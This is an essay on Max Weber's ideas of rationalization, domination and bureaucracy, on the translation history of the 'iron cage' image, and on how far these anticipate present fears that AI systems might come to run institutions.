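# Max Weber's iron cage and the fear of institutions run by AI

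## Weber's account of rationalization and why readers link it to AI

Near the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), the German sociologist Max Weber described a modern economic order that encloses everyone from birth, whether or not they share the beliefs that helped to build it. This image is known in English as the "iron cage." Weber later wrote about what happens to individual freedom as trained officials run more and more offices, firms and states. Some writers on artificial intelligence now have a similar fear. They expect AI systems to take over work and decisions one step at a time, until people have little influence over institutions that still formally belong to them. The result would be AI-run institutions, meaning firms, offices or state bodies in which AI systems make or carry out most decisions, whoever formally heads them.

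Weber (1864–1920) came from a prosperous family, and his father sat in parliament as a National Liberal. He trained in law and became a professor at Freiburg in 1894 and a professor of political economy at Heidelberg in 1896. In 1897, shortly after a bitter quarrel with his father and his father's sudden death, he had a breakdown. By 1903 he had given up regular teaching, which he resumed only in 1919, and he produced most of the work that made him famous between those years. He fervently supported the First World War when it began, but became one of the government's sharpest critics, and by 1917 was campaigning for universal suffrage and a stronger parliament. He died of pneumonia in Munich at fifty-six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* ranks him with Karl Marx and Emile Durkheim as an architect of modern social science. He also knew large organizations from the inside.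 Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills, in their introduction to *From Max Weber* (1946), quote a letter from his year of military service in which he describes barrack drill as "sinking slowly into the night of abysmal stupidity".

### What Weber meant by rationalization

Rationalization is Weber's name for the long process by which calculation, rules and technical method replace custom, personal ties and religious meaning. This definition is simpler than any Weber gave. Kalberg (1980) observes in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality* that Weber nowhere explains his central theme succinctly, and that he often writes "rational" without specifying which kind he means.

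His plainest illustration comes from a lecture to students. Weber (1919), in *Science as a Vocation*, takes the case of a passenger on a streetcar. Unless he is a physicist, the passenger has no idea what sets the car in motion, and he does not need one, because he can count on how it behaves and plan accordingly. Weber bets that the economists in the hall would disagree about why money buys sometimes more and sometimes less. People in societies without such machinery know far more about their own tools. So rationalization does not make individuals better informed about the conditions they live under. What spreads is the belief that one could find out if one wished, that no mysterious forces are at work and that "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation". Weber calls this the disenchantment of the world. (The German word, *Entzauberung*, literally means the removal of magic,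 and Kalberg warns against hearing nostalgia in it.)

Trott, in *The scientific vocation in a disenchanted world*, a recent blog post on the lecture, wonders whether AI is a "re-enchantment" or one more step in mechanization. Weber's streetcar example helps show why either view is arguable. Someone who relies on a language model without knowing how it works is in the same position as the streetcar passenger. But engineers could explain every part of the streetcar, while the developers of a large neural network cannot yet fully trace how it arrives at a given answer. For now, the belief that anyone who wished could find out how such a system works is only partly true.

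Kalberg's survey of Weber's texts finds many rationalization processes, each in its own sphere of life and moving at its own rate. This counts heavily against treating rationalization as a single process with AI as its latest stage. Highly rationalized law arose in ancient Rome, and the Catholic countries of southern Europe adopted it long before they industrialized, while England, which industrialized first, did not. Florence in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries was full of capitalist business, while eighteenth-century Pennsylvania was an economic backwater. From that contrast Weber concluded that capitalism alone could not have produced the moral attitude to work that interested him. Confucianism and ancient Judaism had rationalisms of their own. Weber also held that what is rational from one point of view may be irrational from another.

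The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three features common to Weber's Western cases of rationalization: growing knowledge, growing impersonality and tighter control. People act on systematic knowledge of causes, a worker becomes a number in an account book, and factories and offices discipline conduct so that managers can predict it. It adds that Weber was ambivalent about these changes. Predictable courts and markets let individuals plan their lives and pursue ends they choose, but the same predictability can reduce them to cogs.

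### Formal and substantive rationality

Kalberg sorts Weber's uses of "rational" into four types, two of which matter most to the argument about institutions. In *Sociological Categories of Economic Action*, a chapter of his unfinished *Economy and Society*, Weber defines the formal rationality of economic action as the extent to which quantitative calculation is technically possible and people actually apply it. Accounting in money takes it furthest, because money puts wages, grain and machinery on a single scale. Substantive rationality is the degree to which a given group of people gets an adequate supply of goods, judged by some set of ultimate values. Weber leaves the values open, and his examples include equality, social justice, class hierarchy and the power of a state at war. In law and administration, general rules play the role that money accounting plays in business, so formal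 rationality there means deciding each case by rule, whatever end the rule serves.

An invented example shows how formal and substantive rationality can conflict. A merchant holds 100 sacks of grain, which cost him 7 coins each, in a town where many households are hungry. A distillery offers 12 coins a sack, but the households can pay only 8. He would make a profit of 500 coins by selling to the distillery and 100 by selling to the households. He calculates both profits exactly and sells to the distillery. The sale is formally rational, but it fails by the standard that everyone should eat, even though his bookkeeping is correct.

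If the town now pays hungry households a subsidy of 5 a sack, they can offer 13, the merchant clears 600 by selling to them, and the grain goes to people who will eat it. The subsidy changes the distribution of money, but not the households' hunger or the merchant's method. Weber writes that effective demand, meaning wants backed by money, regulates what profit-making firms produce. He adds that people can learn something from formal rationality about how well an economy meets real wants only if they also know how income is distributed.

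The town could instead forbid the sale to the distillery. Weber mentions temporary bans on selling grain during famines among the historical ways of regulating a market. The households would eat, but the result would be somewhat less formally rational, because in his account the most exact calculation depends on free bidding among competitors. He concludes that the requirements of formal and substantive rationality always conflict in principle, however often they coincide.

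Formal and substantive rationality may coincide quite often. Weber says that if the standard is a minimum subsistence for the largest possible population, the experience of recent decades suggests a relatively high degree of agreement between them. The distillery example is therefore constructed to separate the two, and his distinction does not imply that markets starve people. Talcott Parsons, who introduced the chapter to English readers in *Weber's 'Economic Sociology'*, gave the milder example that when universities depend on gifts and endowments, there is no reason to suppose that the money each receives reflects how much society values its work. He also stressed that the conflict is unstable. As calculation spreads, it offends people's moral standards and they press for interference with the market, which can eventually undermine the conditions that made the calculation possible.

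Weber did not think that abolishing the market would solve the problem. He thought a planned economy without real prices would lose the means of exact calculation, and he doubted that anyone could invent a substitute. In *The Age of Capitalism and Bureaucracy*, the historian Wolfgang Mommsen shows him as a defender of competitive capitalism who openly acknowledged its dehumanizing side but preferred it because he thought it left more room for individual freedom than the alternatives did. Weber did not object to calculation as such, so a comparison with AI that treats him as an enemy of efficiency misreads him. The distinction can still be used to question any automated system. If purchasing software replaced the merchant, the arithmetic would be the same, but the seller would no longer live on the same street as the households.

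### Domination and its three legitimate types

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defines domination (*Herrschaft*) as the probability that a given group of persons will obey a command with a given content. Power is a broader concept, the probability of getting one's way despite resistance, on whatever basis. A bank large enough to push other banks into a cartel has power over them, but Weber does not call this domination until the bank's managers can issue orders that the others obey as orders, under supervision. He grants that the transitions are gradual, with many steps between owing money and debt slavery.

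Anyone who dominates a large number of people normally needs a staff, and the staff as well as the subjects need some reason to obey. Habit, affection and self-interest supply part of it. Weber thought that these were not reliable enough, and that every system of domination also cultivates a belief in its own legitimacy. He classified systems by what people believe:

- Under traditional domination people obey a chief because his position has always carried authority, and tradition binds him as well.
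- Under charismatic domination followers obey a person whom they credit with extraordinary gifts, such as a prophet or a war leader. There are no salaries, careers or fixed rules, and authority drains away if success does. Chinese emperors had to do public penance after droughts and floods.
- Under legal-rational domination people obey rules that came about by a proper procedure, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. A tax inspector may demand a shopkeeper's accounts but cannot order him to paint his shop.

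Weber writes that under legal-rational authority, people owe obedience to an "impersonal order". Officials are replaceable by design, so it is easy to imagine software doing their jobs. But Weber also says that domination depends on the actual presence of one person successfully issuing orders to others. An office where an AI system issues the orders would be impersonal, like his legal type, but would fit his definition of domination only if that definition were stretched somewhat.

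Weber's three types of authority are ideal types, meaning deliberately sharpened models against which one can measure real cases. The term has misled many readers, but "ideal" here does not imply approval. Weber describes the method as the one-sided accentuation of one or more points of view, and calls the result a utopia that nobody will find anywhere in reality. If a minister's nephew holds a ministry post he never trained for, that does not refute the legal-rational type. The type lets us recognize the appointment as a departure from it. Weber adds that he does not at all intend such a scheme to cover all of historical reality. His pure types, including bureaucracy, therefore cannot serve as forecasts without further argument.

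### The texts in order

Weber never set out his view of modern institutions in one place. The passages that later readers stitch together come from these works:

- *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05, revised 1920), on Puritan self-discipline and the rise of modern capitalism.
- The essay on Russia (1906), on the prospects of liberty there after the revolution of 1905.
- The Vienna speech (1909), to a German association for social policy, against its members' faith in officialdom.
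- The writings on parliament and government (1917–18), on how elected politicians might control officials.
- *Economy and Society* (posthumous, 1921–22), which contains the definitions of rationality and domination given above.

Explaining the iron cage through formal rationality calls for some caution, because Weber's formal definitions reached print more than fifteen years after the image. Kalberg also reports the sociologist Friedrich Tenbruck's finding that Weber's idea of rationalization concerned only the West in 1905 and that he later extended it to other civilizations. Weber's widow put *Economy and Society* together from his manuscripts, and scholars still dispute their intended order.

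### Influence and anticipation

Calling Weber a precursor of the fear of AI-run institutions may mean that he influenced later writers, directly or through others, or that he anticipated their idea, even if they never read him. Evidence of influence includes citations, borrowed phrases and a traceable line of readers. Showing anticipation requires comparing the arguments themselves, since shared pessimism is not enough. Either can occur without the other. An author may borrow the phrase "iron cage" for a quite different argument, and someone who has only watched large companies at work may reach Weber's conclusions independently.

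Three claims make the comparison definite enough to test. The first is that the order escapes its makers' control and continues after the motives that created it have faded. The second is that no person or group could change its course by giving a command, even though some people profit from it. The third is that it cannot be undone.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A dictatorship may be very hard to remove even though one man directs it. Nobody directs the price of wheat, but a government can suspend the wheat market by decree. An order that its founders no longer control may be under someone else's control. Weber's position on irreversibility is the hardest to determine. Readers commonly take the end of *The Protestant Ethic* as fatalism, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, his essays on method deny that history has universal laws, and in 1918 he was still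 asking how any remnant of individual freedom could survive.

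## The steel shell of 1905, known in English as the iron cage

Near the end of *The Protestant Ethic*, Weber describes a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing or shell as hard as steel. Talcott Parsons, then a young American sociologist, translated this as "iron cage" in 1930, and most English readers have known the passage in his words ever since. The choice matters because a cage and a shell would affect the person inside differently. The image comes at the end of a long historical argument about work, saving and religion, and makes little sense without it.

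### From calling to compulsion

Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, starts with a religious attitude to ordinary work. The Puritans of the seventeenth century regarded a trade or profession as a calling, a task assigned by God. They took tireless, methodical work as the surest proof of genuine faith, and any resulting wealth as a sign of God's blessing. Pursuing wealth for its own sake was still a sin, as was spending it on luxury or display. A believer held his property only as a trustee and would have to account to God for every penny.

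People who earn a great deal but are forbidden to enjoy it tend to save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cloth merchants each have a capital of 1,000 coins and earn 10 percent a year. One spends all 100 coins of profit on his house and table. The other, a Puritan, lives on 40 and puts 60 back into the business, so his capital grows by 6 percent a year and doubles in about twelve years, while the first merchant's stays at 1,000. Weber admits that nobody can show the strength of this effect with exact statistics. He relies on cases such as New England and Holland, and on English writers of the time, who thought Dutch capital was superior because newly rich Dutch families did not regularly put their money into land.

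The same ethic gave employers sober and unusually industrious workmen, who clung to their jobs as a purpose willed by God. Weber writes that Protestant asceticism legalized the exploitation of this willingness to work, because it treated the employer's money-making as a calling too.

In Weber's account, the Puritan work ethic weakened the religious belief behind it. He quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion must produce industry and frugality, which must produce riches, which destroy religion. Medieval monasteries had gone through the same cycle several times. Weber held that the full economic effect of the great religious movements generally came after the enthusiasm had passed its peak. By the time of Benjamin Franklin, who recommended hard work and thrift in eighteenth-century America, the religious basis had died away and the habits remained. Of a later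 stage, Weber wrote, "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." People then had to keep up the habits whatever they believed, since a firm that slackens loses to its rivals.

Weber says only that asceticism "did its part" in building the modern economic order, so his conclusion could hold even if much of his history is wrong. If the Puritans contributed less than he thought, people today would still have to live by the order's demands. But the argument would lose its claim that this particular order has outlived its makers' motives, which later writers about runaway institutions have most reason to care about.

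### The closing passage

Weber then describes the order as it stood in 1905. It depends on the technical and economic conditions of machine production, which determine "with irresistible force" the lives of everyone born into the mechanism, including people who have no direct part in business. Hanke's *»Bis der letzte Zentner fossilen Brennstoffs verglüht ist«*, an essay for the centenary of Weber's death, quotes the letters he sent home from a journey through the United States in 1904. In the Chicago stockyards he had seen an example of this order, as men gutted and skinned cattle at the speed of the machine that drew the carcasses past them. Yet he told his mother that he found a tremendous magic in the American bustle, in spite of the oil, the smoke and the noise.

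Weber adds that the order will perhaps determine people's lives until the last ton of fossilized coal has burnt. The German phrase is "the last hundredweight of fossil fuel," and Hanke takes it literally, to mean that modern capitalism will collapse when it has used up its source of energy. Her reading has some support in a lecture Weber gave in 1896, where he compared the ancient economy's need for slaves with a blast furnace's need for coal and suggested that exhausted coalfields could bring down a modern culture too. Most of his contemporaries expected the coal to last for centuries, so the end he had in mind was distant.

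Richard Baxter (1615–91), an English Puritan minister, is one of Weber's main sources on the Protestant ethic. In Baxter's view, Weber writes, care for external goods should lie on the shoulders of the saints like a light cloak that they could throw off at any moment. Weber puts the words in quotation marks and cites Baxter's *The Saints' Everlasting Rest*. In *Das „stahlharte Gehäuse“*, Brühlmeier (2024) reports finding the quotation in neither the abridged edition that Weber probably used nor the full one. Thin cloaks appear often in another of Baxter's books, but there they stand for a sinner's poor attempt to hide his conduct. The nearest match is advice to keep earthly things "loose about thee, like thy upper garments," and an 1840 German translation compares these things to a cloak.

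Brühlmeier does not accuse Weber of forgery. Weber often put quotation marks around his own summary of several thoughts, and Baxter did teach believers to hold their possessions loosely. Still, the contrast between cloak and shell is partly a literary construction. Earlier in the same chapter, Weber says that a Puritan's duty to his possessions bore "with chilling weight on his life," so wealth was apparently already a burden to the Puritans.

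In Parsons's translation, fate "decreed" that the cloak should become a cage. Weber's word is *Verhängnis*, which suggests a dark destiny and its consequences and which, according to Brühlmeier, he rarely used. The Puritans were trying to be sure of their salvation, and their discipline helped to produce a modern economy that nobody had planned. The spirit of religious asceticism has since escaped from the shell ("whether finally, who knows?"), and capitalism, which now rests on machines, no longer needs it. The idea of duty in one's calling lingers like the ghost of a dead belief. People who cannot connect their work with some high cultural value, and do not feel it simply as economic compulsion, generally stop trying to justify it. In the United States, Weber adds, the pursuit of wealth often takes on the character of a sport.

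Weber then says that no one knows who will live in the shell in future, or whether there will be new prophets, a great rebirth of old ideas and ideals, or, if neither comes, a petrification dressed up in convulsive self-importance. In 1905 he called this petrification "Chinese," meaning a culture that survives for centuries without movement. The revised edition has "mechanized" instead, and Brühlmeier thinks Weber could no longer use the older label because of his studies of the world religions. Weber never chose among the three futures, and those studies gave him no reason to do so.

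Weber calls the people of the third future the "last men," but Parsons translated the phrase as "last stage," which hid an allusion to Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883) from English readers. *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"* (Baehr, 2001) restores the allusion. Nietzsche's Last Man is comfortable, mediocre and entirely satisfied, and makes everything around him small. Weber describes his version as "Specialists without spirit, sensualists without heart," who imagine that they have reached a height no one reached before. Parsons credited this line to Goethe, but Brühlmeier reports Hans-Christof Kraus's discovery that Weber had polished a sentence published in 1900 by the economist Gustav Schmoller, who had credited an unnamed engineer. So the complaint was already in circulation, and Weber added an account of how such people might come about. He then breaks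 off, remarking that he has strayed into judgments of value and faith that need not burden a historical study.

Weber does not mention bureaucracy in this passage, though many readers remember it as the subject. The compulsion he describes comes from an economic order and its machines. Baehr calls the phrase "iron cage of bureaucracy" an erroneous attribution, and suspects that people have combined Parsons's cage with the "iron law of oligarchy," the sociologist Robert Michels's thesis that a few people end up ruling every organization. Brühlmeier, who counts seventeen uses of *Gehäuse* in Weber's whole work, also dates the bureaucratic meaning later than 1905, when the word stands for triumphant capitalism alone. Weber added the idea of serfdom in 1906, in an essay on Russia, and by 1917 he was writing that bureaucratic organization and the factory were building such a shell together. Even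 Baehr blurs this sequence somewhat when he describes the 1905 image as a picture of human beings under "bureaucratic capitalism."

### How Parsons arrived at a cage

Parsons first read Weber in Heidelberg in the autumn of 1925, when he was twenty-three. Carreira da Silva and Brito Vieira, in *The Protestant Ethic*, a chapter on the translation and its history, report that he needed an intensive summer course in Vienna to bring his German up to university standard, and that he read Weber's book "as if it were a detective story." He began translating it little more than a year later. In a dissertation written in German in 1926, he already attributed a "pessimistic fatalism" about bureaucracy to Weber, and he summed up Weber's picture of capitalism by saying that things govern men. A reader with that impression might well choose the image of a cage, although nobody can show that this is why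 Parsons did.

Parsons gave conflicting explanations of the phrase "iron cage." In January 1975 he wrote to the sociologist Benjamin Nelson that he could not clearly remember how he had arrived at it. He called it "rather free translation," did not recall being aware of John Bunyan's use of it, and thought the likeliest explanation was that it suited the Puritan background, which was also his own. In March 1979 he told another sociologist, Edward Tiryakian, that he was "pretty sure" he had looked up Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* while translating and that it had influenced him. The 1975 account is probably more reliable, because the more definite memory came about fifty years after the event, in reply to a question about the source. Parsons also told Tiryakian that he had in a sense only had to turn Weber's German back into the English of the Puritans. That does not fit the history of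 Baxter's cloak, where there was no English sentence to go back to.

Bunyan was a Puritan preacher who was imprisoned for more than eleven years from 1660, which led him to write his allegory. Its hero, Christian, comes to a house where an interpreter shows him instructive sights. One is a man sitting in an iron cage in a very dark room, sighing as if his heart would break. The man was once a flourishing believer, sure he would go to heaven. Then he stopped keeping watch on himself, gave in to his desires, and hardened his heart until he could no longer repent. He calls himself a "Man of Despair," and says that God has shut him in and that nobody in the world can let him out.

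Tiryakian believed that Weber himself had this scene in mind and identified both with the caged man and with Christian. The conjecture is not absurd, because Weber certainly knew the book. He mentions Bunyan's pilgrim hurrying through the marketplace of Vanity a few pages before the shell passage. But Weber did not use the ordinary German expression for an iron cage, *eiserner Käfig*, which Nietzsche had used. Baehr's stronger objection is that Bunyan's man knows he is being punished, while Weber's last men think they are the summit of civilization.

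### Steel, iron and the case for a shell

Baehr argues that "shell as hard as steel" is more accurate than "iron cage" and conveys a more disturbing idea. Iron is an element that people have smelted for thousands of years, while steel is an alloy that became a mass product only in the 1850s, with the Bessemer process. Steel can also be made very hard or quite flexible. He therefore considers it a better symbol of a modern, human-made order.

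This seems to me the weaker half of the case.

 

Brühlmeier points out that Weber uses the same adjective elsewhere in the study for the "steel-hard" Puritan merchants of capitalism's heroic age, who lived long before the Bessemer process. In 1917, making the same argument about the ethic of professional duty, Weber called the shell *ehern*, an old word for bronze or iron that also means unyielding. He seems to have cared more about the shell's hardness than about which metal it was.

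Baehr's argument about the cage itself is better. A person can wear a cloak or a shell, but not a cage. Prisoners can file through a cage's bars or find its door open. Above all, a cage takes away a person's liberty but otherwise leaves him unchanged, whereas a shell is part of the creature that lives in it. On this reading, Weber feared that capitalism was producing a new and lesser kind of human being, who could no longer step outside the order because it had become part of him. Baehr draws here on David Chalcraft, who had argued that the shell is both the covering each individual carries and the wider order in which everybody lives. In Chalcraft's account, the shell restrains people but also shelters them and leaves them some choices.

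The German noun *Gehäuse* does not settle the matter, because it can also mean a casing or a dwelling, and several translators have preferred "casing" or "housing." Weber often uses it to mean a dwelling. In 1906 he wrote that the empty *Gehäuse* of a new serfdom stood ready everywhere for the masses to move into. In the 1905 passage the spirit of asceticism has escaped from it, and nobody knows who will live there next. Both descriptions fit a dwelling better than a shell that an animal grows. Weber's account of the last men, rather than the noun, gives good support to the idea that the order remakes its inhabitants.

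Other readers have disagreed with Baehr about whom Weber was worried for. The sociologist Richard Swedberg told him in a letter that the image was meant to capture the fate of the common man, particularly the suffering of the industrial worker. Baehr doubts it, because for most of his life Weber showed little concern for ordinary people's comfort and cared chiefly about whether a society brought out the best or the worst in human beings. The text partly supports both views. Weber describes the exploitation of willing workers earlier in the chapter, but the closing passage mentions only people who are pleased with themselves.

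Douglass (2016), in *"Shell as Hard as Steel" (Or, "Iron Cage")*, observes that the image has no commonly accepted meaning. Scholars have used it creatively, and Weber himself used the German terms in various ways over his career. That is a good reason not to read the 1906 serfdom or the 1917 officials back into 1905. It matters less for interpreting the 1905 passage itself, where the three uses of *Gehäuse* stand close together and clearly refer to the same thing. Baehr does not want to abandon the phrase "iron cage". He calls it a great coinage in its own right and grants that it keeps an echo of the original, since Weber did want his readers to feel confined.

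### Is a contented inhabitant a prisoner?

The difference between a steel shell and an iron cage is easiest to see in someone content with her way of life. A woman who prices insurance policies for a large firm might be good at her job, comfortably paid and fond of her colleagues, and might never have wished to live any other way.

If the shell is Bunyan's cage, a contented worker is not in it, because Bunyan's prisoner grieves and wants to get out. On Swedberg's reading, she is a fortunate exception, and one should look at the people whom the work is wearing down. On both readings, one can more or less find out whether the order harms people by asking them, and an order that made everybody content would have solved the problem.

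The cage can also be read as a constraint that need not cause despair. On this reading, whether a worker who is content with her job is caged depends on what would happen if she changed her mind. If she gave up paid work she would lose her home, and if she worked at half the pace somebody else would soon have her job. She is like a person in a locked room who has never tried the door, and Weber's "we are forced" is true of her although she does not feel it. The remedy would be a way out, such as savings, shorter hours or an income that does not depend on employment.

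On Baehr's reading, a worker's contentment is part of the problem. The order has shaped her wishes as well as her working day, so a way out would not help much, because she would not take it. This view is darker than Parsons's and harder to test. If misery is evidence that the shell hurts people and contentment is evidence that it has remade them, nothing the people inside it report can count against the theory. Applying the theory requires a standard for what people ought to be like, apart from what they want. Weber had such a standard. In his inaugural lecture at Freiburg in 1895, he said that political economy should be concerned with what kind of people future generations would be, not with their well-being. Readers who find this arrogant can reject his judgment of the "last men" and still accept that people cannot leave the shell.

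The Puritan was also content in his way, and like her he wanted to work. But he could say what the work was for in terms that did not come from the work itself, and she may never have felt the need to. On Weber's account, she also lacks a way out that was open to a rich Puritan whose faith cooled, who could buy land and live like the gentry, as successful families often did. Brühlmeier is more skeptical about this second difference. He suspects that the image of the light cloak suggests a freedom of choice that Weber did not ultimately grant even to the Puritans.

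The philosopher Karl Jaspers, who revered Weber, used the word *Gehäuse* more than 150 times in a book of 1919, and meant by it the fixed beliefs and habits that support a person's life. For Jaspers, someone who realizes that other ways of living are possible has begun to dissolve the shell. Brühlmeier objects that this turns a social structure into a private state of mind. The woman at the insurance firm may see her situation clearly and still have to go to work on Monday.

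Weber seems to argue in the first half of his passage that people are trapped in the steel shell, and in the second half that their character is changing. Anyone who cites the passage as a forerunner of present fears about AI should say which half they mean, since people could lose their say over institutions without becoming what Weber calls "last men".

### Whether Weber thought it inevitable

Parsons uses "irresistible" and "inexorable" to describe the power of the economic order and its goods over people's lives, and the words fairly convey what Weber wrote. They describe a power over individuals in the present. Earlier in the study, Weber calls the capitalist economy an immense cosmos that a person is born into and cannot in practice alter, "at least as an individual." In that passage he leaves open what many people acting together might do.

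Weber hedges almost every clause about the future, but some of the hedges are missing in English. He writes that no one *yet* knows who will live in the shell, and Parsons dropped the "yet." Parsons's "last stage" sounds like the final phase of history, while Weber's "last men" names a type of person who may or may not prevail. Baehr reports that Guenther Roth, another translator of Weber, found a similar omission in Gerth and Mills's translation of Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. Where Weber says that a polar night lies ahead, they left out a word meaning "for the time being." He was warning Germans about the hard years after their defeat, but in English he seems to foresee the end of civilization. These changes are small, but they all make Weber sound more fatalistic.

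From the 1890s on, Weber expected capitalism to end, so he did not think that the shell of 1905 would stand forever. Hanke quotes a lecture note from that decade in which Weber wrote that the end of the technical revolution would bring a twilight of the gods for capitalism. He agreed with the Marxists that capitalism would end, but not that anyone could calculate its course from a law of development. He considered the exhaustion of coal, the return of state regulation and the growth of monopolies as ways it might end, and he did not expect either of the last two to set people free. In 1919 he discussed the question in a letter to Otto Neurath, an economist who had worked on socializing the economy during the revolution in Munich. Weber wrote that the free economy of the past would probably not return, though nothing absolutely certain could be said, and that he would not shed a tear for it.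 He also called the proposals for a planned economy an irresponsible folly.

Roth goes further and reads the passage as a call to realism, meant to persuade unworldly German Protestants that industrial capitalism had come to stay and that Germany should make use of it. Baehr accepts the warning against turning Weber into a prophet of decline, but insists that Weber was still troubled about humanity's future. Weber's essay on Russia supports Baehr. In it, Weber writes that whatever personal freedom people do not win now, or in the next few generations, while the economy is still in turmoil, they will perhaps never win once the world is economically "sated" and intellectually "replete." Warning people that their time is limited would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

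Weber saw some relief for individuals in the meantime. Brühlmeier points to a 1915 essay in which Weber treats art and erotic love as the two worldly forces that can carry a person out of rational routine. Neither changes the routine. His language hardened as bureaucracy took up more of his attention. In his 1920 preface to his collected essays on religion, he describes all of modern existence as confined, "absolutely" and inescapably, in a *Gehäuse*, a shell now made up of trained officials.

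## Bureaucracy as a living machine

The officials who make up the shell in Weber's later writings work for private organizations as well as the state. He used "bureaucracy" to mean administration by trained, salaried people with fixed duties, who keep written files, follow general rules and answer to a superior. He found it in factories, banks, churches, armies and political parties as well as in ministries. In *Political Writings*, he calls it "quite ridiculous" to imagine the slightest difference between office work in a private firm and in government. He also holds that real power in a modern state lies with the people who manage its administration from day to day, not in parliamentary speeches or royal pronouncements.

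### How the features make decisions predictable

Weber listed the features of bureaucracy more than once, and the lists differ, as Sager and Rosser note in *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021). The longest, which he wrote between 1910 and 1914 and never revised, appears in *Economy and Society* (English edition, 1978). It describes six features in rather abstract language, so an invented example may help. A baker wants to open a shop on the ground floor of her house and needs a permit from the town.

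- Each office has its own area of business, set by law or regulation. One office issues permits for shops, so the baker knows where to apply, and a clerk in the tax office has no power to hold her up.
- Higher offices supervise lower ones. If the clerk refuses her, she can appeal by a fixed route, and a clerk who expects a review has a reason to decide as his superior would.
- Officials work from written documents and keep them. If the clerk retires halfway through, his successor can read what he told her. The office also keeps its money apart from the officials' own, so her fee does not end up in the clerk's pocket.
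- Officials have specialized training. Two clerks who learned to read building plans in the same way will probably agree on whether her oven stands too close to the wall.
- The post takes up the official's full working capacity. In earlier times official business was usually a sideline, and a part-time clerk who owned a bakery himself might let her application wait.
- The office follows general rules that people can learn. The baker, or her lawyer, can work out the likely answer before she applies.

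Weber's official is appointed from above, usually keeps his post for life, and draws a salary according to rank, with a pension. In return he owes loyalty to the purposes of the office rather than to any person. These terms mean he does not need the gratitude of the people he serves. An elected official may need the gratitude of party bosses, who in Weber's view gave him his post and will decide his next one. Weber thought it well known that the federal judges appointed by American presidents were more capable and more honest than elected judges.

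Permanent offices with fixed powers are rare in history. Weber notes that the rulers of large ancient empires carried out their most important measures through personal trustees, table companions and court servants, whose powers were loosely defined and granted only for the task at hand.

Critics have found Weber's list of features inconsistent. Sager and Rosser also report that organizational theorists could not establish whether the features occur together. Finding that no actual office has all six would not necessarily refute an ideal type. The criticism matters more for Weber's argument that bureaucracy is very hard to get rid of. If the features can easily be separated, a town could keep the files and the examinations and give up the lifelong careers.

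### The machine and the judge

Weber attributes the spread of bureaucracy to its technical superiority over every other form of organization. He writes that a fully developed bureaucracy is to other forms what machine production is to production without machines. Its advantages include precision, speed, continuity, strict subordination, and lower material and personnel costs.

Weber was comparing bureaucracy mainly with committees and local notables, people of standing who governed in their spare time. He says that until shortly before he wrote, the cheapest option for the Prussian treasury was to leave local administration in the east almost entirely to the landlords. But for complicated work, he thought paid officials were more precise than unpaid ones and often cheaper in the end. He did not compare bureaucracy with options a manager might consider now, such as contracting the work out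 or leaving it to small, self-managing teams.

Weber adds that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized" (the quotation marks are his), meaning that it excludes from official business love, hatred and every other personal feeling that can't be calculated. He says capitalism prizes this quality. It protects the baker from a clerk who dislikes her family, but it also works against her if she had a good reason for applying a day late and the rule allows no exceptions.

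Supporters of democracy, like businessmen, want impersonal officials. They demand equality before the law and hate privilege, so they need officials who decide by rule, and Weber concluded that bureaucracy inevitably accompanies modern mass democracy. He saw that they also want officials to have short terms and as little power as possible, which brings them into conflict with the bureaucracy that their own fight against the notables helped to create.

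Weber's most extreme example is a judge. He argues that a firm with expensive machinery and exact accounts has to be able to predict what a court will do, much as it predicts the performance of a machine. It cannot do so under what he calls cadi justice, named after the Islamic judge, in which a judge settles each case by his own sense of fairness. The label misrepresents real Islamic judges, who worked within an elaborate body of law. In a bureaucratic state with rational laws, the judge resembles a vending machine. The documents, costs and fees go in, and a judgment comes out with some more or less valid reasons for it. Lawyers of the time angrily rejected this picture, and Weber suspected they did so because consistent bureaucracy does push judges some way toward it.

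England, which industrialized early and without Roman law, does not fit this account well because its judges came from the ranks of practicing advocates. Weber answered that English judges were strictly bound by precedent, which made their decisions calculable too, and that the advocates had shaped the law to suit clients with capitalist interests. So a business needs a predictable court, but not necessarily a bureaucratic one. Weber says in a note that modern capitalism did not begin in the countries that were models of bureaucracy. He thought capitalism and bureaucracy had become connected later and now belonged together.

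### The Vienna speech of 1909

Weber's personal reaction to all this is clearest in a speech he gave in Vienna in 1909, at a meeting of the Association for Social Policy, a body of scholars who wanted the state to do more about social problems. Adolph Wagner, one of its senior economists, firmly believed in public ownership. Weber (1909), in *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, took Wagner to have claimed that the profits of the Prussian railways benefited the poor, and replied that they came mainly from the poor.

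Weber agreed with his opponents on the technical merits of bureaucracy. He said that no machinery in the world works as precisely or as cheaply as this "human machine," and that its advance was irresistible. He then reminded Wagner's generation that when they founded the association, they were a small minority who asked for more than technical results while everybody else applauded the new industrial machinery. He told them they were now in danger of applauding the same mechanization in government.

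Weber went on to say that modern firms calculate the performance of every individual. Each worker becomes a small cog in the machine and thinks only about whether he can become a bigger one. Weber saw the same attitude among officials, and above all among students who hoped to join them. He said that ancient Egypt had minor officials at every level and a bureaucracy that had never been equaled, and that modern society was moving toward the same system on a technically better and far more mechanical basis. He got a laugh by saying that people would flee to a desert island if the world were full of professors. He thought a world full of cogs would be worse, because it would contain only people who need order and become nervous and cowardly when it wavers for a moment.

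Weber called it impossible to stop this development and asked what anyone could set against the machinery. English translations of his question differ. In the one that J. P. Mayer printed in 1944, Weber wants to keep "a portion of mankind" free from the parceling-out of the soul. In a newer translation, Weber (1909), in *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"*, wants to protect "the rest of humanity" from it. The German phrase, *einen Rest des Menschentums*, is closer to "a remnant of humanity," a more modest hope than either translation suggests.

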